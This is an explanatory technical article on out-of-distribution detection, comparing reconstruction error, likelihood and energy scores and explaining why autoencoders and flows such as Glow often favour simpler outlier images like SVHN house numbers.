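# Reconstruction error, likelihood and energy as scores for out-of-distribution detection

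## The detection task, the scores and the AUC

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a new input comes from the same source as the data used to train a model. Much of the literature calls it anomaly, outlier or novelty detection. In the version covered here, the training data is all in-distribution, such as unlabelled photographs of one kind, and includes no examples of what the detector should later reject. The detector gives each test input x a numerical score s(x). It calls x OOD if s(x) is at or above a threshold τ and accepts it otherwise. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) describe this as a hypothesis test on a single sample and observe that most modern detectors end with the same rule, whatever kind of model produces the score.

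Leaving OOD examples out of training is a handicap when good examples exist, but usually they don't. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that labelled anomalies are rare, and that the few collected seldom cover all the ways in which an input can be odd. The usual strategy is therefore to model the normal data and look for departures from the model.

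A deployed system needs OOD detection because a neural network returns an output for any input of the right shape. A skin lesion classifier will name a lesion when given a photograph of a carpet. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) cite medical imaging and autonomous driving as areas where OOD inputs can compromise predictions. Jaziri and colleagues mention subtler cases, such as images from a different acquisition protocol or a change in the population, where the input still looks ordinary and the prediction may show no sign of a problem.

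The threshold τ can be set using in-distribution data alone. If τ is the 95th percentile of the scores of a few thousand held-out in-distribution images, about 5% of future in-distribution images will raise a false alarm. However, we can't tell from in-distribution data how many OOD images will score below τ. The right choice of τ depends on the harm each kind of error causes. A missed anomaly is very harmful in medical diagnosis, while constant false alarms can make a monitoring system useless. Because the harm varies between applications, researchers mostly evaluate the score without choosing a threshold.

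### Three scores

**Reconstruction error** needs a model that turns an image into something else and back again. If f is an encoder, which compresses the image x into a short code, and g a decoder, which expands the code into an image, then

R(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

Reconstruction error is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, summed over pixels. The hope is that a model trained to reproduce one kind of image will reproduce other kinds badly. Absolute differences or a structural similarity index can replace the squared difference.

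**Negative log-likelihood (NLL)** needs a model that assigns a probability density p(x) to every possible image:

NLL(x) = −log p(x)

The negative log-likelihood is high where the density is low. It is the score closest to the standard definition of an anomaly, which Ruff and colleagues give as a point in a low-probability region of the normal data's distribution.

**Energy** is a function E(x) that defines a density through the Gibbs formula

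p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z

Here T is a positive temperature, usually set to 1, and Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)/T) over all possible images. Dividing by Z makes the density integrate to 1. For a 32×32 colour image, the integral runs over 3,072 dimensions, and nobody can compute it directly.

For detection nobody has to. Taking logarithms gives

NLL(x) = E(x)/T + log Z

and Z depends on the model's weights but not on x. So within one trained model the NLL is the energy, rescaled by a positive factor and shifted by a constant. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Structured Energy Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, use exactly this step: the images with density below some cut-off are the images with energy above a matching cut-off. The same holds for any strictly increasing function h. If s(a) > s(b), then h(s(a)) > h(s(b)), so the ranking of the images stays as it was and the threshold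 moves from τ to h(τ). Energy and NLL computed from the same model are one detector under two names.

That equivalence holds only within a single model, because Z differs between models. An energy of 40 in one model cannot be compared with an energy of 50 in another. The invariance also applies only to functions of the score, not of the image. Re-encoding every image with an invertible nonlinear transformation multiplies the density by a factor that varies from image to image, which can reorder the NLLs. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) avoids this dependence on the encoding by concentrating on outliers where the data distribution has zero density, which no invertible re-encoding changes.

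Reconstruction error is not, in general, an increasing function of the negative log-likelihood (NLL), and Yoon and colleagues remark that the two criteria rarely coincide. An image can have a small reconstruction error and a low density, or a large error and a high density.

The popular "energy score" for classifiers is different from the energy meant here. It is −log Σ exp f_c(x), where f_c(x) is the classifier's raw output for class c. As Jaziri and colleagues note, it comes from classifier outputs without modelling a density. It also requires class labels in training.

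### Which model supplies which score

An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to minimise the reconstruction error on the training images, usually with a code much smaller than the image so that it cannot simply copy its input. It defines no probability distribution, so reconstruction error is the only one of the three scores it provides.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds the probability distribution that a plain autoencoder lacks. Codes follow a fixed prior, typically Gaussian, and an image is the decoder's output plus Gaussian noise. The encoder returns a distribution over codes instead of a single code. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) explain in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, that the exact likelihood involves an intractable integral over all codes. Training instead maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable lower bound on the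 log-likelihood. A VAE therefore provides both a reconstruction error and the negative ELBO, which can be used in place of the NLL.

A normalizing flow, or flow, maps the image through a chain of invertible transformations to a vector of the same size with a simple known density. The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact density of the image, and therefore its exact NLL. Reconstruction error is useless here because applying the map and then its inverse returns every image unchanged, whether or not it is in-distribution. Glow is the flow used most often in OOD comparisons.

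Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN and its successor PixelCNN++ also give an exact NLL. They put the pixels in a fixed order and compute p(x) as the product of the conditional probabilities of each pixel value given those before it. They have no latent code to decode, so they give no reconstruction error.

An energy-based model is a network that outputs E(x) directly, with few restrictions on its architecture. Standard training lowers the energy of the training images and raises that of negative samples, which a sampling procedure generates from the current model. The resulting energy ranks images in the same order as the NLL. Zhai and colleagues instead train their model by score matching and use the same network to compute a reconstruction, x − ∇E(x), which is the image after one gradient descent step on the energy. Their model therefore provides both an energy and a reconstruction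 error as scores.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, Gaussian noise of random strength is added to an image, and the network predicts either the clean image or the noise. A test image is scored by adding noise at several strengths, denoising each noisy copy with the network, and averaging the squared distances to the original. This score is a kind of reconstruction error, although it doesn't involve a compressed code. Diffusion models can also provide a likelihood. Duarte and colleagues describe how to compute it by recasting the denoising process as a continuous-time flow.

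### The AUC

The AUC measures how well a score separates OOD inputs from in-distribution inputs, without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input, with ties counting one half. For example, if three in-distribution images have scores 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD images have scores 3, 5 and 6, the OOD image has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs. The exception is the pair with OOD score 3 and in-distribution score 4. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

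AUC stands for "area under the curve" (it is also called AUROC). The curve is the receiver operating characteristic, which plots the share of OOD images caught against the share of in-distribution images that cause false alarms as the threshold drops. In the example, lowering the threshold past 6 and 5 catches two of the three OOD images with no false alarm. Passing 4 causes the first false alarm, passing 3 catches the last OOD image, and passing 2 and 1 causes the other two false alarms. The area is 1/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 = 8/9 again. Squaring all six scores doesn't change the AUC because it keeps them in the same order.

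An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5, whatever the proportion of OOD images in the test. This makes results easy to compare, though Ruff and colleagues warn that the AUC can look too favourable when OOD inputs are very rare. If one image in ten thousand is OOD, even a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 100 false alarms for each OOD image.

A score with an AUC far below 0.5 is inverted, meaning that it separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and tested it on images of uniform grey. The AUC was 0.006, so the separation was almost perfect, but the photograph had the larger reconstruction error in about 994 of every 1,000 pairs. Both reconstruction error and likelihood can be inverted, because autoencoders can reconstruct outliers accurately and models can assign higher likelihood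 to OOD images.

Flipping the sign would raise this AUC to 0.994, but it would also lower the same autoencoder's AUC on images of random noise from 1.0 to 0. Choosing the sign therefore requires knowing which kind of OOD input to expect, and the task doesn't provide that information. Newer detectors can have the same problem. When Javid and colleagues tested the diffusion-based detector DiffPath with house-number images as the in-distribution data, its AUC was 0.919 on CIFAR-10 and 0.328 on faces, so neither sign suits both. Reporting the better sign for each test set would also raise every AUC to at least 0.5, even for a useless score. A rule that flags both unusually low and unusually high scores is legitimate if both cut-offs are set beforehand from in-distribution data, but it is effectively a new score and needs its own evaluation.

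### Datasets and tests

Nearly all the evidence comes from a small number of image datasets, plus two artificial ones that take a few lines of code to generate.

| Dataset | Content | Size in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale, 10 classes | 28×28 |
| FashionMNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags, greyscale, 10 classes | 28×28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 32×32 |
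| CIFAR-100 | Colour photographs, 100 classes | 32×32 |
| SVHN | House numbers from street photographs, colour | 32×32 |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities, colour | 178×218, usually cropped and shrunk |
| ImageNet32 | About 1.3 million varied photographs, shrunk | 32×32 |
| Constant grey | One random grey value for the whole image | Any |
| Noise | An independent random value for every pixel | Any |

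In a dataset-against-dataset test, one dataset is in-distribution and another supplies the OOD images. Yoon and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32 against FashionMNIST, SVHN, CelebA, constant grey and noise. Javid and colleagues used each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA as the in-distribution set against the other three, which makes twelve pairs. Difficulty varies widely between pairs. Noise is a sanity check, and every model for which Yoon and colleagues report a noise result reached an AUC of 1.0, which suggests that poor results elsewhere do not come from failed training. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is hard, especially when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution set. The best of the thirteen detectors that Javid and colleagues compared had an AUC of 0.880 with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and 0.657 with the roles exchanged.

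Two datasets differ in brightness, contrast, sharpness and background as well as subject, and a detector can score well using only the differences unrelated to subject. The hold-out class test removes most of these. It trains on nine of the ten MNIST digits, treats the tenth as OOD, repeats the procedure for each digit and averages the ten AUCs. Pen strokes, image size and black background stay the same, so the detector has to pick out an unfamiliar shape. Ruff and colleagues call such designs "k-classes-out" and object that anomalies from a single class are all alike and may represent real anomalies poorly.

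How researchers tune a detector also matters, for the same reason that sign-flipping does. Yoon and colleagues chose settings using an OOD set that they kept out of the reported test. They used constant grey images for the MNIST hold-out test and MNIST digits for the tests on colour images. Javid and colleagues tuned nothing on OOD data. Neither group tuned on the test images, but Yoon and colleagues' approach gives the detector some information about what OOD data can look like, so AUCs from the two papers are not strictly comparable.

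### Holding the model fixed

A clean test of whether reconstruction error detects OOD images better than likelihood takes one trained model, freezes its weights and computes both scores on the same test images. Any difference in AUC is then due to the score. Comparing an autoencoder's reconstruction error with the NLL of PixelCNN++ cannot settle the question, because the models also differ in architecture and training objective. Matching the architectures helps, as Yoon and colleagues did for all their autoencoder-based methods, but identical layers trained on different objectives still end up with different weights. The single-model comparison is possible only with VAEs, diffusion models, and energy-based models that also yield a reconstruction. Autoencoders, flows and autoregressive models offer one usable score each, so their AUCs always measure the score and the model together.

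## Reconstruction error in autoencoders and why outliers are reconstructed

An autoencoder's score is the distance between an image and its reconstruction from a short code of d numbers. The layer that holds the code is called the bottleneck. Researchers commonly try values of d between 2 and 256 for MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels.

The training loss includes only in-distribution images, so using the error as an OOD score requires assuming that a model trained only on normal data reconstructs normal inputs more accurately than abnormal ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, states this assumption as a premise.

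The bottleneck gives this assumption some support. With a code of d numbers, the decoder's possible outputs form a surface of at most d dimensions, in a space with hundreds or thousands. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the error cannot be smaller than the distance from the image to this surface. Almost every conceivable image lies far from the surface, which is why random noise is so easy to detect. Many real images also lie far from it. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) describes an example in which a picture of a shoe, added to the test data, had the highest error of all. Yoon and colleagues report an AUC very close to 1 for every model they trained on MNIST and tested on FashionMNIST.

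But the bottleneck doesn't determine where the surface lies away from the training data. The surface can pass through or near very different images, and the autoencoder then reconstructs those images well, which is called outlier reconstruction.

### The linear case

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the d-dimensional flat subspace closest to the data and replaces each point with the nearest point in that subspace. A linear autoencoder, which has no nonlinear functions between its layers, learns the same projection when training reaches the optimum. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) builds on this result, which dates from the 1980s. The reconstruction error is a point's squared distance from the subspace, so it doesn't depend on where the point lies along the subspace.

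Probabilistic PCA fits a Gaussian distribution to the same data, so it also supplies an NLL. Suppose the data lie in a plane and follow a Gaussian with mean zero, variance 9 along the horizontal axis and variance 1 along the vertical axis. If d = 1, PCA keeps the horizontal axis. For a point (a, b),

R = b²

NLL = a²/18 + b²/2

where the NLL omits a constant that is the same for all points. The table compares two outliers.

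| Point | Reconstruction error | NLL | Share of data with lower error | Share of data with lower NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0 | 5.56 | 0% | 99.6% |
| (0, 3) | 9 | 4.5 | 99.7% | 98.9% |

The two scores rank the points in opposite orders. If every OOD input were at (10, 0), the reconstruction error would have an AUC of 0 and the NLL an AUC of 0.996. If every OOD input were at (0, 3), the reconstruction error would do slightly better than the NLL (AUC 0.997 against 0.989), because ordinary variation along the horizontal axis raises the NLL of in-distribution points but does not help detect this outlier.

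Ideally, the error would rise as the density of the training data falls, according to *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025). In the example, however, the error stays at zero along the horizontal axis while the density falls from its peak to almost nothing. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026) notes that minimising squared error is equivalent to maximising a Gaussian log-likelihood of the residuals with a fixed variance. This accounts for the term b²/2, but the reconstruction error leaves out the other term, a²/18, which measures how unusual the code is.

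### Zero error at any distance

Bouman and Heskes prove that PCA perfectly reconstructs every point in its subspace, as it does (10, 0). Let V be the matrix whose d columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the PCA subspace, so that a centred data point x, written as a row, has the reconstruction xVVᵀ. Any point in the subspace has the form a = cVᵀ for some row vector c. Its reconstruction is cVᵀVVᵀ, which equals cVᵀ = a because VᵀV is the identity matrix, so the error is zero. To place such a point a far from all the training data, they project the data onto the subspace, start at the edge of the projected data and move outwards within the subspace. The distance to every training point grows without limit while the error stays at zero.

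The same proof applies to linear autoencoders. At the optimum, the encoder matrix is VC for some invertible matrix C and the decoder matrix is C⁻¹Vᵀ, so C cancels in their product. Bias terms only shift the data to mean zero.

Autoencoders can also reconstruct outliers that lie between groups of training data. Yamaç and colleagues prove that a linear autoencoder that reproduces several subspaces must also reproduce every linear combination of points in them. If the training data lie on two crossing lines in three-dimensional space, an autoencoder that reproduces both lines reproduces the whole plane through them. Outliers elsewhere in that plane then have zero error, like the training data, so the AUC is 0.5. Only a nonlinear map can reproduce the two lines and nothing else.

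Nonlinear autoencoders can do this in principle, but training does not require it. Most use the ReLU function, which returns a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Bouman and Heskes argue that beyond the edge of the training data, no further ReLU units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one there and the linear argument can apply again. They trained small autoencoders with a one-number code on two-dimensional artificial data. When the data were 100 points from a single Gaussian, the error was almost zero in a region well outside the data, and lower there than in much of the area where the data lay. Such regions were even larger when the data lay along a curve. Autoencoders with sigmoid units, which flatten out for large inputs, did not extrapolate in this way, but when the data formed two clusters, a sigmoid autoencoder had a strip of low error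 between them.

To look for the same behaviour in images, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded each point on a grid over the code space into an image, then ran that image through the autoencoder. One of these images resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. A second autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with a minimum of 1.61 on the training images.

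These images show that an autoencoder can reconstruct an outlier with near-zero error even with a very narrow bottleneck, but not that this is common. Bouman and Heskes used the decoder to search for them, and whether they found any depended on the random seed and the choice of digits. Some regions disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. One low-error region away from most of the data decoded to a slanted 1, which is a valid digit. Yamaç and colleagues reproduced the model for 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on the seven other digits, where its AUC was 0.866. So the score works fairly well on average for real digits, but it has failures that in-distribution data can't reveal.

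### Adding the distance between codes

Real digits from outside the training class can also have lower errors than many digits in it. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained autoencoders on one MNIST digit at a time. An autoencoder trained on zeros, with a 16-number code, reconstructed some examples of other digits with less error than at least 48% of the test zeros, so any error threshold that rejected those examples would also reject at least that share of the zeros. They propose the same explanation as in the linear case, that the images lie near the decoder's surface but in a part of it far from the codes of the training data.

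Their remedy is to measure that distance as well. The Mahalanobis distance of a code z from the training codes is

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

where μ is the mean of the training codes and Σ their covariance matrix. It measures distance in standard deviations, allowing for correlations. The combined score is D plus the reconstruction error, after dividing each by its standard deviation on held-out in-distribution images. In the PCA example, the point (10, 0) has D = 10/3, and the NLL is exactly half of D² + R. The remedy therefore puts back roughly the term that the reconstruction error leaves out.

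The combined score raised the AUC for eight of the ten digits. The AUC rose from 0.778 to 0.836 for 8, the hardest digit, and from 0.861 to 0.912 for 3. It fell from 0.999 to 0.998 for 1 and from 0.920 to 0.802 for 5. The average over the ten digits rose only from about 0.92 to 0.93. This comparison somewhat favours the plain error, because Denouden and colleagues used the code size at which the plain error did best for each digit. With a 16-number code and zeros as the training class, for example, the AUC rose from 0.979 to 0.995.

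A single mean and covariance describe the codes well only if the codes form one roughly elliptical cloud. This is plausible for one digit but less so for several, since the mean of two clusters can fall in the empty space between them. Bouman and Heskes found that their blend of 0 and 1 fell in such a space, on the border between the codes of the two classes. They doubt that distances in code space are reliable in general.

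### The width of the bottleneck

If the code has as many numbers as the image has pixels, the autoencoder can learn to copy its input, and every error shrinks towards zero. Yoon and colleagues saw this with points in the plane, where an autoencoder with a three-number code became almost an identity map and its error was of little use for identifying outliers. Detection starts to get worse well before the code is as long as the input. The table gives the AUC of the reconstruction error for three MNIST tests as the code gets longer.

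| Numbers in the code | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 0–8, OOD digit 9 (Yoon and colleagues) | 0.626 | 0.748 | 0.825 | 0.614 | 0.525 | 0.506 | 0.546 | 0.556 |
| Trained on 0, all others OOD (Denouden and colleagues) | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.854 | 0.954 |
| Trained on 2, all others OOD (Denouden and colleagues) | 0.872 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.827 | 0.738 | 0.696 | 0.715 | 0.699 |

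All three rows peak at a code length of 4 or 8 numbers. With shorter codes, the autoencoder reconstructs its own training class poorly. Yamaç and colleagues show for the linear case, under some simplifying conditions, that a bottleneck that is too narrow keeps the directions that all groups of the data share and drops those specific to each group, so normal inputs get large errors. With longer codes, outliers become easier to reconstruct. The best code length differs between tests, and finding it requires OOD examples, because the error on in-distribution images generally keeps falling as the code gets longer.

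An autoencoder with a wide code doesn't always learn to copy every input. One that Yoon and colleagues trained on MNIST reproduced blank images, letters from other alphabets and fragments of digits, but not an image of a shirt.

### Recombined parts

Yoon and colleagues attribute the success with letters and fragments to compositionality, meaning that an autoencoder trained on digits learns to reproduce strokes and curves and can then reproduce new arrangements of them. To test this, they built HalfMNIST, which blanks out the upper or lower half of a digit, and ChimeraMNIST, which joins the top of one digit to the bottom of another. An autoencoder trained on all ten digits had an AUC of 0.523 on the half digits, barely above chance, and 0.761 on the chimeras. The low score on half digits could also be due to their being simpler than whole digits. The chimeras have about as many strokes as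 real digits, so they are better evidence for recombination.

The same explanation fits the hold-out test with digit 9, because laying a 4 over a 7 gives something like a 9. Yoon and colleagues suspect that longer codes make recombination easier by spreading each image's description over more numbers, which would explain the decline in the table's first row.

### Simple images

An image with little detail is easy to reproduce, whatever the training data. This is why the previous section's CIFAR-10 autoencoder had an AUC of 0.006 on uniform grey images. Particle physicists call this effect complexity bias. Finke, Krämer and colleagues demonstrated it in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (2021) by swapping the roles of two classes.

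Finke and colleagues used 40×40-pixel images of jets, the sprays of particles that come out of a collision. Jets from light quarks or gluons are simple and mostly form one bright spot, while jets from top quarks have three prongs and more non-zero pixels. An autoencoder trained on the simple jets detected top jets as outliers, but the same design trained on top jets did worse than chance at detecting the simple ones. Even among jets with equal numbers of non-zero pixels, the autoencoder trained on top jets reconstructed simple jets better than top jets.

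Excess capacity was not the cause here, because after about 100 passes through the data the autoencoder still ignored most of the dimmer pixels of a sample jet, though it reproduced the four brightest very well. A model this limited has a large error on anything complicated, including its training class. It detected top jets partly because they are harder to reconstruct, so a good AUC in one direction can't show that an autoencoder has learned what its training data look like. The digit 1, one of the simplest digits, may be another example. With 1 as the training class, Denouden and colleagues got an AUC of at least 0.998 at every code size they tried. When Yoon and colleagues held out the 1 instead, their autoencoder's AUC was 0.131.

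Experiments on photographs show the difference between a model that copies everything and one that reconstructs simple images best. Yamaç and colleagues trained models on sharp, clean photographs and tested them on degraded ones. They measured reconstruction quality in decibels, where 10 more decibels mean a squared error ten times smaller. A plain autoencoder copied both kinds of image almost perfectly, reaching 63.04 decibels on clean images and 62.72 on strongly blurred ones. Its AUC averaged 0.568 over seven blur tests. A VAE reached 27.59 decibels on the clean images and 37.01 on the blurred ones, so its squared error was almost nine times smaller on the outliers. This is because the VAE loses fine detail, and blurred photographs contain little of it. The VAE's AUC averaged 0.133.

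One response is to flag unusually small errors too, as the *FAIR Universe* challenge does with maps of cosmic matter. This would catch the grey images but miss the digits that Denouden and colleagues found, whose errors fall in the middle of the normal range. Training can also penalise good reconstructions of inputs outside the data, as the normalized autoencoder does. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) says that complexity bias remains a significant challenge and that density estimation suffers from similar biases.

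### The choice of distance

If an autoencoder reconstructs an outlier exactly, the error is zero under any distance measure, so changing the measure doesn't help. When reconstructions are imperfect, the choice of measure can reverse the ranking, because squared error gives more weight to large mistakes than absolute error does. Suppose one reconstruction gets a single pixel wrong by 0.9, and another gets 100 pixels wrong by 0.05 each. The first image looks more like an outlier under squared error (0.81 against 0.25), but the second does under absolute error (5 against 0.9).

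The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches by their average brightness, their contrast and the correlation between their pixels. It equals 1 for identical patches, so 1 − SSIM can serve as the error. For a patch with mean brightness 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05, a reconstruction that makes every pixel 0.1 too bright has a squared error of 0.01 per pixel and a 1 − SSIM of about 0.02. A flat grey reconstruction with the right brightness has a squared error of only 0.0025, but its 1 − SSIM is about 0.74 with the usual constants. SSIM therefore suits outliers with unfamiliar texture, and squared error suits those with unfamiliar brightness or colour. Yoon and colleagues list all three distances as options but don't compare their AUCs.

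Distances can also take account of which errors are normal. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) replaced the squared length of the residual r, the input minus its reconstruction, with rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where Σ is now the covariance of the residuals on in-distribution data. A residual of 2 in a direction where the variance is 4 contributes 1 to this score, while a residual of 0.5 where the variance is 0.01 contributes 25. Squared error would give them 4 and 0.25. The autoencoder worked on features that a pretrained vision network extracts from medical images, not on pixels. The average AUC over five tests was 0.816 with squared error and 0.860 with the weighted distance. A plain PCA residual reached 0.850, so a linear model achieved most of the gain over the autoencoder's squared error.

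The size of the input matters as well. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, starts from the fact that a ReLU autoencoder is linear within each of many regions. In the region containing x its output is Γx + B for some matrix Γ and vector B, so the triangle inequality gives

‖x − (Γx + B)‖ ≤ ‖I − Γ‖ ‖x‖ + ‖B‖

where ‖x‖ is the norm, or length, of x. The ceiling on the error falls as the norm of the input falls. In the extreme case, an autoencoder without bias terms copies an all-zero image exactly. The inequality is only a ceiling, though, and the outliers of Bouman and Heskes can have an enormous norm and no error.

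Zhou's autoencoder also reconstructs features, in this case from the second-to-last layer of a classifier trained with labels. Classifiers tend to produce features of smaller norm for unfamiliar images, which pushes the error of OOD inputs down. Zhou therefore divides the error by the norm of the feature vector v, whose reconstruction is ṽ:

‖v − ṽ‖ / ‖v‖

Dividing the error by the norm can change the ranking, because the norm differs from image to image. An error of 1 on a vector of norm 2 is smaller than an error of 4 on a vector of norm 20, but after division it is larger (0.5 against 0.2).

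The effect was large on some datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and cropped images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, as the OOD data, the AUC rose from 0.075 to 0.981. On cropped images from TinyImageNet it rose from 0.367 to 0.986. On three other OOD sets, it rose from 0.80–0.82 with the ordinary distance to about 0.95. Dividing by the norm can hurt when the error is measured on pixels. A uniform light grey image has almost no error and a larger norm than most photographs, so the division would make it look even less like an outlier.

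## Likelihood in flows and autoregressive models and why it favours simpler images

In the earlier PCA example, reconstruction error missed an outlier that the NLL caught. Flows and autoregressive models compute the NLL exactly, so they should avoid that failure. But like autoencoders, they tend to give low scores to images with little detail, even when the training data contained nothing like them.

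### Computing the likelihood exactly

Let f be a flow's invertible map, z = f(x) the latent vector of an image x, and p_z the fixed latent density, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula is then:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales volume near x. f maps a small region of image space to a latent region with the same probability. If the latent region has three times the volume, the density in image space is three times the latent density.

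Computing the determinant of an arbitrary 3,072 × 3,072 matrix for every image would be slow, so Glow uses layers whose determinants are quick to compute. A coupling layer splits its input into halves a and b. It leaves b unchanged, feeds b to a neural network that outputs scales s and shifts t, and replaces a with exp(s) × a + t. Inverting the layer means recomputing s and t from b, subtracting t and dividing by exp(s). The log-determinant is the sum of the numbers in s. Between coupling layers, Glow mixes the channels at each position with a small invertible matrix, whose log-determinant is also quick to compute. The log-determinants of all the layers add up to the second term of the formula.

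For an autoregressive model, taking logarithms turns the product of conditional probabilities into a sum:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

A PixelCNN can output a probability for each of the 256 values that the next pixel could take. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an image is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities given to its actual pixel values. For example, three successive values with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16 add 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 bits to the NLL. A PixelCNN assigns an image a probability, while a flow assigns it a probability density. Researchers usually add a little random noise to the pixel values when they train a flow, which makes the two more comparable.

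Papers mostly report the result in bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

where D is the number of pixel values, 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The three values above average 7/3, or 2.33 bits per dimension. A model that considered all 256 values equally likely would score 8. For images of the same size, bits per dimension rank inputs exactly as the NLL does. They also have a practical meaning, because a lossless compressor built from the model would need about that many bits per pixel value to store the image.

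### House numbers are more likely than photographs

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles needs fewer bits for house numbers than for new photographs, although it should need more. The table gives the average bits per dimension for two Glow models.

| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | OOD dataset | Constant image | Random noise |
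|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 | 8.686 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 | 15.773 |

The difference in log-likelihood between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. The whole histogram of SVHN scores was shifted, so a few odd images could not have caused the difference. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) repeated the test in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* and got an AUC of 0.083 for both Glow and PixelCNN++.

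Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) also trained a Glow on SVHN, and it needed 2.057 bits per dimension to encode SVHN test images. The CIFAR-10 model needed only 0.332 more, although its training data was not house numbers. Both models encode house numbers in fewer bits than the CIFAR-10 model needs for the kind of photographs it was trained on.

The same inversion appeared with a PixelCNN and a VAE, and with a Glow trained on faces and tested on SVHN. A Glow trained on ImageNet gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, than to ImageNet. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping training early would not have helped, since the likelihood curves for CIFAR-10 and SVHN never crossed.

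The effect occurs in only one direction. A Glow trained on SVHN correctly gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than SVHN images, and one trained on MNIST did the same for FashionMNIST. The autoencoders trained on particle jets had the same asymmetry.

### Is the determinant to blame?

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a latent log-density and a log-determinant, and Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) examined each term separately. SVHN images had slightly lower latent densities than CIFAR-10 images, which is the right order, but their log-determinants were higher by a larger amount, so their total likelihood was higher. This suggested that the determinant might be at fault, especially because maximum-likelihood training favours an f that expands volume and so reacts strongly to small changes in the image.

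To test the suspicion, they trained a Glow model whose coupling layers shift values but don't scale them. The determinant is then the same for every image and can't affect the ranking. SVHN images still had the higher likelihood, so the inversion doesn't require a varying determinant.

They then derived an approximate condition for it. Let p* be the training distribution and q an OOD distribution with the same mean x₀. Expanding log p(x) to second order around x₀ and averaging over each distribution gives

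E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr(H(Σ_q − Σ_p*))

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's log-density, log p, at x₀, Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Near a peak the log-density curves downwards, so data with less variance around the peak have a higher average log-likelihood.

For the constant-volume Glow, with pixels treated as uncorrelated, the difference between SVHN and CIFAR-10 becomes

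(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²)

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are how much CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the three colour channels, summed over all positions in the image. The α's depend on the weights of the channel-mixing matrices, and σ² is the latent variance. The squared α's can't be negative, so the formula predicts an inversion for essentially any weights. Swapping the two datasets changes the sign, which explains the asymmetry. The formula also predicts that moving pixel values towards mid-grey raises the likelihood, and it did for both datasets.

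Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. Their derivation relies on an expansion that is accurate only near the mean. It also treats the shifts in the coupling layers as constants, although a network computes them from the image, and leaves out the correlations between pixels.

Correlations between pixels can reverse the result. Suppose pairs of neighbouring pixels in the training data have variance 1 each and a correlation of 0.9, while OOD pairs are independent with variance 0.5 each. A Gaussian model that ignores the correlation gives the OOD pairs an average log-likelihood 0.5 higher than the training pairs. A Gaussian with the training data's covariance gives the OOD pairs an average log-likelihood 1.63 lower, because independent pixels often differ by more than strongly correlated ones.

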